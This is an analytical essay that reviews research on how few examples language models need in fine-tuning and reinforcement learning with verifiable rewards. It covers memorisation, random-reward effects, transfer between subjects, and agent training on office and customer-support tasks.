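In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 817 mathematics problems with written solutions. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its score rose from 79.4% to 94.8%. Fine-tuning the same model on 100,000 problems from another collection lowered its AIME score to 6.5%, which Ye and colleagues blame on carelessly chosen solutions. The original model's 16.5% is a fairer baseline than the 6.5% from which they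 measure their improvement.

Producing the 817 training examples took far more than 817 problems. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and removed those that existing models could solve too easily. Some solutions came from human experts and others from models such as DeepSeek-R1, which had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning, so the examples passed on some of what those models had learned by practice. The quality of the writing also affected results. In a separate test with 500 problems, training on the best-organised solutions gave an AIME score about 15 percentage points higher than training on the worst.

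In their most informative experiment, Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters but less mathematics and code in its pretraining. The same 817 examples brought it to only 10.0% on AIME. They conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the newer model already had, and that the number required depends on how complete that knowledge is. The two models may differ in other ways, but a gap of 47 points with identical examples is hard to explain if the examples supplied the mathematics. Ye and colleagues also suggest that a few good examples could activate any reasoning skill if pretraining has covered the subject, but nobody knows whether it has for much office work.

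*s1* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 1,000 questions and reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 to 15 correct answers out of 30, and reached 56.7% with a technique that controls how long the model works before answering. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 questions added little. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 reasoning traces were judged correct, so the model probably didn't learn much new mathematics from them, but it may have picked up the habit of working at length and checking each step.

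### One problem and two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR to a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using training sets of very different sizes, the smallest containing one example.

| Training problems | Best score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| 1 | 74.0% |
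| 2 | 76.0% |
| 16 | 71.6% |
| 1,209 | 75.2% |
| 7,500 | 75.4% |

Each score is the best that its run reached at any point, so all of them are somewhat inflated. Adding more training problems after the first barely raises the score. If the model had been learning new mathematics from the problems, it should have learned far more from 7,500 of them than from one.

The single problem asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The model could often solve it before any training. At that point, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, but the answer key used for the rewards has 12.8.

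The count of one also leaves out how many times the model attempted the problem. It made 1,024 attempts at each training step and reached 74.0% after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. This is the most sample-efficient result in the field when counting problems, but it took more attempts than the number of mathematics exercises most people do in a lifetime. Much of the gain came early, though. Training on a different problem brought the model to 64.0% after only 20 steps, or about 20,000 attempts.

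Wang and colleagues also trained the model in ways that gave it nothing to learn from the reward. In one version, they removed the reward and kept only a part of the training objective that encourages varied output, and the score still rose to 63.4%, about 70% of the gain from the full method. In another, they set the correct answer to 929725, a number the model never produced, and the score rose to 64.4%. They think much of the improvement from training, whether on one problem or thousands, may come from correcting the format of the model's answers. Training on some problems, including the one about the sail, raised the score clearly more than correcting the format would.

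Results on another model family were weaker. Training on one problem raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8%, although training on 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%. *LIMR* (2025) claims that 1,389 well-chosen problems match or beat the full set of 8,523 for RLVR. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the single-problem method to physics, chemistry and biology.

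### Did the training teach anything new?

Some of these gains may involve remembered answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem word for word. The Qwen model had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

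The smaller model that Wu and colleagues audited could also complete 20% of the AIME problems from 2024, which casts some doubt on *LIMO* and *s1*. But they didn't audit the larger model that Ye and colleagues used, and memory is unlikely to explain all of its gains. Its score rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on a test that Ye and colleagues built themselves, based on a 2024 Chinese mathematics competition.

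Experiments with random rewards gave the strongest reason for suspicion. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, an open research model, improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that this training switches the Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

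Wu and colleagues tested this on randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the same Qwen model, even beyond what it could reach before training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made the model worse. So RLVR can improve a model on problems it hasn't seen, but the earlier gains from random rewards seemed to come from memorised problems.

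*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination doesn't explain its results, because its training datasets aren't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This only partly answers the objection, since Wu and colleagues had found leaked *test* problems.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a better challenge in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also using synthetic problems. They worked with OLMo 2 because its developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage that uses carefully selected, more task-focused text. Both learned from the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the attempts, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs, and the later one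 gained 13.7.

In another version, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the standard instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised another checkpoint's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The training included no mathematics problems and no information about which answers were right, so whatever improved had to be in the model already.

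The high scores overstate how reliably this works. Most runs gained far less than the best one, which the researchers could identify only by checking against correct answers. This variation between runs may explain part of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues, who described training with random rewards as highly unstable. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, models and settings.

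Mao and colleagues gave the same RLVR training, with correct rewards, to two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. One reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A company that finds two models equally bad at bookkeeping therefore can't assume that they need the same amount of bookkeeping data. The data each model was trained on earlier could matter more than its current score.

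*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined what RLVR changes within an answer by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The training raised the average score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% with no other substitutions.

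The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% comes to about 250 substitutions per answer, which is more than the title's "a few decisions" suggests. The substituted tokens also had to come from the trained model. With the untrained model's own first choices at those positions, the score was 14.7%, only slightly better than with the opening word alone. RLVR had taught the model which token to choose at many points in a solution, even though the untrained model could write almost everything in between.

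Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models without RLVR training catch up with RLVR-trained ones if both get enough attempts at each problem. This suggests that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. On either reading, the small-data results of 2025 measure how few examples a model needs to use mathematics it learned in pretraining. They don't measure how many it would need to learn a task that pretraining barely covered.

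### Why RLVR starves on unfamiliar tasks

Many RLVR methods compare a group of attempts at the same task. An attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the score

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all attempts in the group get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and the group contributes nothing.

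Suppose a model makes eight attempts, each of which succeeds with probability $q$ and earns a reward of 1 or 0. All eight succeed with probability $q^8$ and all eight fail with probability $(1-q)^8$. The chance of a group without any signal is therefore

$$q^8+(1-q)^8.$$

Mehta and colleagues calculate that 43% of groups of eight attempts carry no signal when a task's success rate is 10%, and 66% when it is 5%. Dividing eight by the share of groups that do carry a signal gives the average number of attempts needed for one useful group.

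| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups without signal | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 5% | 66% | 24 |
| 1% | 92% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 1,004 |

When successes are rare, the last column is close to $1/q$, so if the success rate is ten times lower, the model needs about ten times as many attempts before it learns anything from the task. A model that never succeeds would need infinitely many. Larger groups of attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed, and even then, with a success rate of 0.1%, there is a 36% chance that all 1,024 attempts in a group fail.

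In Wang and colleagues' experiment, two of the training problems almost never produced a reward, one because its answer key was wrong and the other because it was too hard. Training on each of these alone raised the model's MATH-500 score to only 54.0% and 45.0%, while the other single problems raised it to between 64% and 74%.

*Partial credit* gives the model something to learn from before it can complete a task. Mehta and colleagues, who work at the data company Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on programming tasks with many separate requirements. The reward is the fraction of requirements that the model's program meets, unless it breaks something that worked before, in which case the reward is zero:

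$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{nothing existing breaks}]\times\frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{requirements set}}.$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task with 12 requirements, and they meet 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 9 of them without breaking anything. Pass-or-fail rewards give all eight attempts zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The average attempt meets 5.25 requirements, so with partial credit, training favours the four that met six or more.

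Partial credit lets a model learn from tasks it can't yet finish, but only if some attempts get further than others. Somebody also has to divide the job into parts that a program can check. Experts wrote the requirements and tests for the Surge AI tasks. For bookkeeping, an accountant might have to specify that the bank balance matches, that each invoice has the right tax code and that no payment appears twice. Partial credit reduces wasted attempts, but it can increase the expert work needed for each task.

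The training run was fairly small. It used eight attempts at each of 1,700 tasks, or about 14,000 in all, and improved the model on several other programming tests. The total is less than 1% of the attempts behind the single-problem result, and eight attempts per task is far below the hundreds or thousands that Patel describes. But Kimi K2.7 Code was already a strong programming model, and could presumably achieve partial success on the average task easily.

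### What AI companies buy

The amount of expert data that AI companies buy suggests that a thousand examples aren't enough for most jobs. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply this data. They want specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers, and consultants to produce templates for market research. Patel thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and grading rubrics and explain their reasoning. He contrasts this with an educated person, who doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

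Davidson mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, in an effort called Project Mercury. He also notes that companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowdsourced labelling to work by qualified experts, and that the startup Mechanize builds RL environments out of real software.

According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year over the past two years. Some of the tens of billions they spend on computing also goes towards making data. Some guesses put that share at around 20%, which would add billions more at each company. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for AI developers, told the site that the supply of experts limits the work. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material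 the model reads, and few people are skilled enough at such attacks to design the tasks. McIntyre has a commercial interest in the work being hard, but he also warns that going too fast produces "slop".

The spending conflicts with the experiments less than it first appears to. Competition mathematics is unusually well documented online, with problems, full solutions and discussions. The steps of building a financial model, which Davidson gave as an example of missing data coverage, are much harder to find. A small set of examples can draw out mathematical skill that a model has already learned, but the model may have to learn financial modelling almost entirely from the examples.

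Patel's inference from spending to poor sample efficiency is still weaker than he suggests. A company that sells one model to lawyers, bankers and programmers has to cover thousands of tasks, so even a model that needed only 50 examples of each would create a large market for training data. Businesses also want fewer mistakes than a benchmark score of 57% implies, and the last few points of reliability can take more data than all the earlier ones. Some of the purchased tasks are probably used to test models rather than train them. Neither Patel nor McIntyre plots performance on any single job against the number of expert examples. Without such a plot, it's impossible to tell from the spending whether the five-hundredth banker's examples still improved the model.

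## Does training on mathematics and code improve reasoning in other subjects?

AI companies would need to buy less expert data if training a model on mathematics or programming also made it better at law or accounting. Researchers test this by training a model with RLVR in one subject and comparing its scores in other subjects before and after. This measures skill transfer but not how much data it saves, because the researchers don't then train the model in the second subject and count how many fewer examples it needs.

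### Practising mathematics and copying solutions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, report some of the largest gains. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model (one that has only been pretrained). They trained one copy with RLVR on about 47,000 mathematics problems, and other copies on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. The larger Qwen3-32B generated those solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers.

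| Test | Base model | After RLVR | After copying solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
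| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

RLVR and fine-tuning on worked solutions improved mathematics by about the same amount, but the fine-tuned copy got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning had also changed the model more. When they asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned copy's reply contained 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 in the RLVR copy's reply. The 158 included "Hmm" and many repetitions of "Wait", apparently because fine-tuning had taught the model to deliberate over everything as if it were a mathematics problem.

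This doesn't show that rewards made the difference. The fine-tuned copy imitated another model's writing, while the RLVR copy learned from its own attempts, so the difference could instead come from whose text each copy learned from. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a method between the two. A small student model wrote its own attempts, and a teacher model trained with RLVR guided it token by token. A student trained this way on mathematics improved in all three other subjects they tested. This fits the idea that learning from its own attempts protects a model's other abilities, but the method also allowed very little of the student to change, which would have protected them anyway.

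The gains in the table are less even than an average would suggest. Planning accounts for about two-thirds of the RLVR copy's total gain on the science, programming, planning and medical tests. Every copy scored between 65% and 69% on planning, whichever way it had learned, so the base model's 10.7% probably reflects answers that the grader couldn't read as well as bad plans. (The paper gives the RLVR copy's average on these four tests as 60.0%, but its own scores average 51.0%.)

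Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released models, using an index that divides a model's relative gain in other subjects by its relative gain in mathematics. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. The index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small, so the raw scores are a better guide. For the four reasoning tests, one of their own fine-tuned copies had an index of 741.5 and the RLVR copy had 79.6, although the RLVR copy scored higher on three of the four.

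### Law, finance and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less transfer. They trained one copy of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on mathematics, a second on programming, and a third on questions that depend on knowledge of other subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. They then tested all three on 16 benchmarks, including ones for law, finance and medicine.

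The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points across everything else. It improved at programming, so the losses came from the knowledge-heavy subjects, where the copy trained on programming also got worse. Strangely, the copy trained on knowledge questions got worse at them and better at mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that skills carry over between subjects with fixed logical steps, such as mathematics and programming, but not from these to subjects that require interpretation.

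Their conclusion that transfer is equally weak in other models is too strong. When they repeated the mathematics training on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, which was statistically significant. They also compared 18 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the released models scored 2.9 points higher in the subjects they were trained on and 3.2 points lower elsewhere, but six of the 18 improved elsewhere. From smallest to largest, three sizes of one programming model changed by +2.6, −23.3 and +24.3 points outside programming. These differences probably reflect changes in how reliably each model gives its answer in the expected form, since the same training method is unlikely to have badly damaged the middle-sized model's reasoning and greatly improved the largest model's.

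Zhu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for knowledge questions. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each on one of four subjects (mathematics, programming, general knowledge or writing SQL database queries), and tested each copy on the other three. Training on mathematics raised accuracy on the general-knowledge questions, which included law and medicine, by at least 25.9 points.

The "at least" is there because Zhu and colleagues report lower bounds, which a model's true accuracy should exceed with high probability. For a subject the model hasn't trained on, the bound is

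$$\text{true accuracy}\ge\text{measured accuracy}-\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of test problems, $n$ is the number of attempts at each, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 2.4 points below the measured score. The reported gains are therefore slightly too small, and the reported losses slightly too large. The worst of the 12 pairings was from SQL to mathematics, where the bound was 4.0 points below the base model's score. The measured loss was probably closer to 1.6.

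Nine of the 12 pairings showed an improvement. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, and training on any of the other subjects improved general knowledge. Only one of the other subjects helped with mathematics. Training on other subjects raised SQL by up to 7.7 points, but accuracy on it stayed low. No copy trained on another subject had a bound above 13% for SQL, while training on SQL itself brought the bound to at least 56%.

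The two studies started from models at different stages of training, which probably explains much of their disagreement over law and medicine. Hu and colleagues used a model already trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. If mathematics practice helps other subjects mainly by teaching a model to work through a question before answering, a model that already does this has little left to gain. The newer study's scoring also favoured finding transfer. Zhu and colleagues counted a general-knowledge answer as correct only if the model put it in a marked box, as it also had to in mathematics, so some of the 25.9 points may have come from learning to use the box.

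### Which subjects gain from training elsewhere?

The subject being tested seems to matter more than the subject the model practised. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B base models with RLVR on 3,000 examples from one of six subjects:

- mathematics;
- programming;
- science questions;
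- logic puzzles;
- "simulation", which means predicting what a program will output, or what input it received, without running it;
- questions about tables of data.

Cheng and colleagues found that models improved substantially at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they were trained on them directly. They saw nearly the same pattern in both sizes of model. They suggest that pretraining contained a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so training in almost any subject could draw out what the model had already learned. They didn't measure how much of each subject was in the pretraining data, so this remains a hypothesis.

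Simulation is very close to programming, so a model that had improved its general ability to reason about code should be better at working out what a program does. Finished programs are common online, but step-by-step records of programs running are probably much rarer. If so, the training data has a gap here, as with financial models.

Some tests may have improved little because they are hard, not because their subjects are rare in pretraining, and the experiment can't easily separate the two explanations. Within mathematics and programming, training in other subjects raised scores on easier tests such as MATH-500 far more than on harder ones such as AIME. The tests that showed almost no improvement, including the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, also had the lowest starting scores. A model that almost always fails a test will show little improvement on it, whether the subject is rare in pretraining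 or just hard. Difficulty may also explain why training on only one of the other three subjects improved mathematics scores in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which used mathematics problems up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the 7B model on a full range of mathematics problems and another mostly on hard ones. The second scored higher on AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs (73.1% against 82.3%). Its HumanEval score collapsed after about 100 training steps. A developer who picks training problems only to maximise a mathematics score may lose some of the benefit in other subjects.

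Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, generated new tasks automatically so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers. Their library covers over 100 kinds of task, grouped into categories such as algebra, geometry and games. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, on one category at a time.

Practice on algorithmic tasks raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Practice on games instead raised the algebra score to 45.6%. In a separate experiment, however, training on several games raised the score on a new game from zero to only 3.3%. Game practice therefore helped far more with algebra than with a new game. This is easier to explain if the model could already do much of the algebra and needed only a little training of some kind to do it reliably than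 if it was learning a general skill from the games. The score on ARC-type puzzles fell from 6.5% to about 4.2% after training on either algebra or games.

### How much of the transfer is answer format?

In most of these experiments, a program looks for the answer in a particular place and marks the response wrong if the answer isn't there. A model can therefore score higher in every subject at once by learning where to put its answers.

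Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, provide the best evidence of this, although they draw a different conclusion from some of it. They trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles. The puzzles were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying from what people say about one another, and zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues. The mathematics data contained 10,000 competition problems, 10,000 rounds of the number game Countdown, or both.

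In all six mathematics runs, the average puzzle score rose and the average programming score fell. Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and often hurts programming. The individual scores from training on competition problems alone don't fit that conclusion very well.

| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
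| Knights and knaves | 17.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.3% | 21.5% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.1% | 82.0% | 82.9% | 78.1% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 64.8% | 39.2% | 62.8% | 53.6% |

The base model's score on zebra puzzles rose by 21 points, but it also rose to 31.2% after training on programming, and the instruct model scored 31.5% without any of this training. The base model probably already had much of the ability but failed to answer in a usable form. The instruct model's zebra score fell in all three mathematics runs, sometimes only slightly, so its higher puzzle average came entirely from knights-and-knaves puzzles.

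The supposed harm to programming is also doubtful. HumanEval and MBPP both test the ability to write short programs, yet the base model gained 12 points on one and lost 26 on the other. Li and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the difference comes from the prompt template, the fixed text around a question that sets the format of the reply. They took the base model after training on knights-and-knaves puzzles and changed only the template. Its MBPP score was 3.0% with a blank template, 51.8% with the one used in training, and 64.4% with Alibaba's usual one. Puzzle training therefore seems to have lowered the model's MBPP score by 13 points with the training template, but hardly at all with Alibaba's. No template was best for every task. The same model scored 30.7% on zebra puzzles with the training template and 0.6% with Alibaba's.

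Templates may also explain a direct conflict between two of the studies. Cheng and colleagues tested two models that other groups had trained on mathematics from the same Qwen2.5-7B base. Those models scored 0.6% and 1.0% on zebra puzzles, compared with 21.5% for Li and colleagues' version. The puzzles and training data weren't identical, but a difference in templates alone can produce a gap that large.

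Learning the answer format can't explain all of these results. Cheng and colleagues continued each run until scores stopped rising, which gave the model time to learn the expected layout. They found the same pattern in the 32B model, which already follows instructions better. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the RLVR copy gained 11 points on programming while the fine-tuned copy lost 8, although both had learned how to present answers to mathematics problems. Very large gains from very low starting scores deserve the most suspicion, including those on SQL. Zhu and colleagues' SQL task requires the model to query a database over several turns and put its final answer between special tags, and the base model got only about 5% right. Accuracy on SQL may have stayed low after training on other subjects because that training didn't teach the model this procedure. That would also explain why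 SQL looks so isolated even though it is common in public code.

### General reasoning or knowledge from pretraining?

The transfer that format doesn't explain could occur because practice in one subject teaches a model to reason better in general. Alternatively, the model could already have the ability, and training in any subject could make it more likely to use it. This second explanation extends the one-example results described earlier. The explanations differ on which subjects should improve, what should happen when an untrained model gets more attempts, and what further practice should achieve.

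In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, unfamiliar puzzles benefited much less from training than school mathematics did. If training taught general reasoning, they should have benefited at least as much. Mathematics also improved after practice on knowledge questions, puzzles and games, even when that practice barely helped with the subject being practised. These results favour the explanation from pretraining, but nobody measured pretraining coverage, and the poorly covered subjects were also difficult.

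Giving a model many attempts at each problem is a more direct test. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. In 64 attempts, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{64}\approx 73\%.$$

If training raises a model's single-attempt success rate on a problem from 2% to 20%, the untrained model could already find the solution with enough attempts. If the untrained model never succeeds, however many attempts it gets, a trained model that does succeed has learned something new.

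Cheng and colleagues ran this comparison with models trained on all six subjects together. On AIME, the untrained 7B model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, the trained models kept their lead. So RLVR seems able to teach a model something new, but the evidence comes from puzzles that were part of the training. In mathematics, which also improves after training on other subjects, the 7B model seems mostly to have become more reliable at what it could already do, but the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its untrained version on AIME however many attempts both had. Cheng and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the results because they change with the settings that control how varied a model's answers are.

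To calculate their bounds, Zhu and colleagues compressed everything that training had changed in a model into as few bits as possible. For the model trained on mathematics, this came to 7,726 bits, or less than a kilobyte. Adding that kilobyte to the base model is enough to raise its general-knowledge accuracy by at least 25.9 points. Zhu and colleagues don't use the compressed size to explain this gain, but a kilobyte is only about half a page of text, so it can't contain the law and medicine needed to answer the questions. That knowledge must have been in the base model. The kilobyte could still contain a useful habit, such as working through a question before answering it. One could fairly call that a general reasoning skill, but a model only has to learn it once.

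Further practice would then bring little more transfer, as Hu and colleagues found. When they trained their small model on more mathematics, the gap between its gains in mathematics and its results elsewhere widened and then levelled off. If each extra problem had improved general reasoning, scores in other subjects should have kept rising too.

The effect also depends on the model family. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same kinds of generated mathematics tasks and tested both on MATH, a set of competition problems. The Qwen model rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while the Llama model rose from 45.1% to 46.2%. They started almost level, so the difference probably comes from what each had learned before. Some of it may be due to memorisation, because Wu and colleagues showed that other Qwen models had seen many problems of this kind in pretraining.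 Most experiments on transfer use Qwen models, so their results may overstate the benefits of RLVR in general.

The pretraining explanation fits more of the results, though it has to be combined with the effects of answer format and a general habit of working step by step. It doesn't easily explain the legal and medical results in Hu and colleagues' study, since pretraining must have included a great deal of law and medicine. One possible answer is that reasoning for longer won't supply a legal rule or other fact that the model doesn't remember. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would use a subject invented after pretraining, teach the model the answer format in advance, and allow many attempts at each question.

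They also used small models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and at most tens of thousands of training problems. Frontier models are much larger and go through far more reinforcement learning. The 32B model's lead on AIME suggests that larger models might learn more from RLVR, but it doesn't show that they would transfer more. Among the released models, Hu and colleagues found that gains in practised subjects grew faster with size, on average, than gains elsewhere.

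### Mixing subjects

Experiments that train a model on several subjects together come closest to measuring data savings, because the model practises the tested subject as well as others. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on all six of their sets of 3,000 examples. It did about as well in each subject as a model trained on that subject's 3,000 examples alone, and sometimes better. Li and colleagues had mixed results. Adding programming and puzzles to mathematics raised the average mathematics score from 47.5% to 49.8%, but adding mathematics and programming to the same puzzle data lowered the puzzle score from 62.0% to 49.7%.

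Neither group reduced the number of examples in one subject to see whether training on the others could replace them. The experiments show that mixing subjects usually does little harm, but not whether a model trained on mathematics and programming would need fewer accounting tasks, say 2,000 instead of 8,000.

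## Does training an agent on one kind of job improve it at another?

The experiments in the previous section tested models on questions they could answer in one reply, but most jobs take many steps with tools and files. In 2026 Surge AI, whose programming tasks came up earlier, published three experiments that trained agents on such work and tested them on tasks from elsewhere. The agents improved on those tasks in all three experiments. Surge AI sells training tasks, so it benefits if people believe that these tasks teach general skills.

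### Office work that improved programming

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from Alibaba, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web searches and files, and none is software engineering. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same training run, gives the example of reviewing a company's software subscriptions. The agent has to find the contracts, collect usage figures from each product's dashboard, convert the prices to a common basis and recommend which contracts to cancel.

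The untrained model completed so few of these tasks that reinforcement learning had little to reinforce. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on 3,000 good attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on one pass through the 363 tasks, with eight attempts per task, or about 2,900 attempts in all.

| Test | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
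| Held-out office tasks | Same as training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing code in real projects | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is probably not luck. The test has 731 tasks, so a gain of 5.8 points means about 42 more solved. Ritchie and colleagues count 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, so it must have failed about 35 that the untrained model solved. If training had made no difference, a split this uneven would happen about once in 10,000 tries. But these counts may not all come from the same evaluation. The companion paper also lists 12 held-out office tasks that only the trained model solved, while the model's score of 27.5%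 on the 40 tasks means it solved only 11. On Terminal-Bench 2, which has about 89 tasks, the gain is two or three tasks and could easily be chance. The researchers also did only one training run, and a second might give different results.

Counting only the 363 tasks makes the training look more sample-efficient than it was. Successful attempts typically run to 80,000 to 100,000 tokens, so 3,000 demonstrations would contain 240 to 300 million tokens. That is roughly as much language as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood, although much of the text in the demonstrations is tool output. Nobody tested the two stages separately. Some of the improvement in programming may come from imitating Kimi K2.6, which could have learned its working methods from programming.

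The training also had more in common with the tests than "office work" suggests. Some training tasks used a terminal, where programming agents also do much of their work. Mehta and colleagues reused some of Toolathlon's tools and looked at Toolathlon scores when choosing which model to train. However, the training data contained no test tasks.

The reward gave credit for effort as well as results. An attempt that met one requirement in ten would normally earn 0.10, but it could earn 0.40 if it made six tool calls, used more than three different tools and finished normally. This may have taught the model to keep trying where it used to give up. In an earlier evaluation, the same model's score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from zero to 16.5%, and Mehta and colleagues accept that part of this gain could come from the model starting and finishing more tasks.

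Transfer from office work to programming may also be easier than the reverse, since programming was among the subjects in the previous section that gained most readily from practice in others. Forecasts that start with automated AI research depend on the reverse.

### A simulated shop and 1,700 programming tasks

The second experiment used Corecraft, a simulated customer-support department at an online shop for computer parts. The agent has 23 tools for working with over 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 support tasks with 16 attempts at each. Its pass rate on held-out support tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

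On tests from outside Corecraft, the model gained 7.4 points on the retail part of τ²-Bench, 6.8 on Toolathlon (from 18.8% to 25.6%), 4.5 on a test of calling several functions at once, and 2.0 on a simpler function-calling test. The largest gain is near transfer, because the retail part of τ²-Bench is also customer service for a shop. Toolathlon is the better test of far transfer, because its tasks include grading coursework and managing servers.

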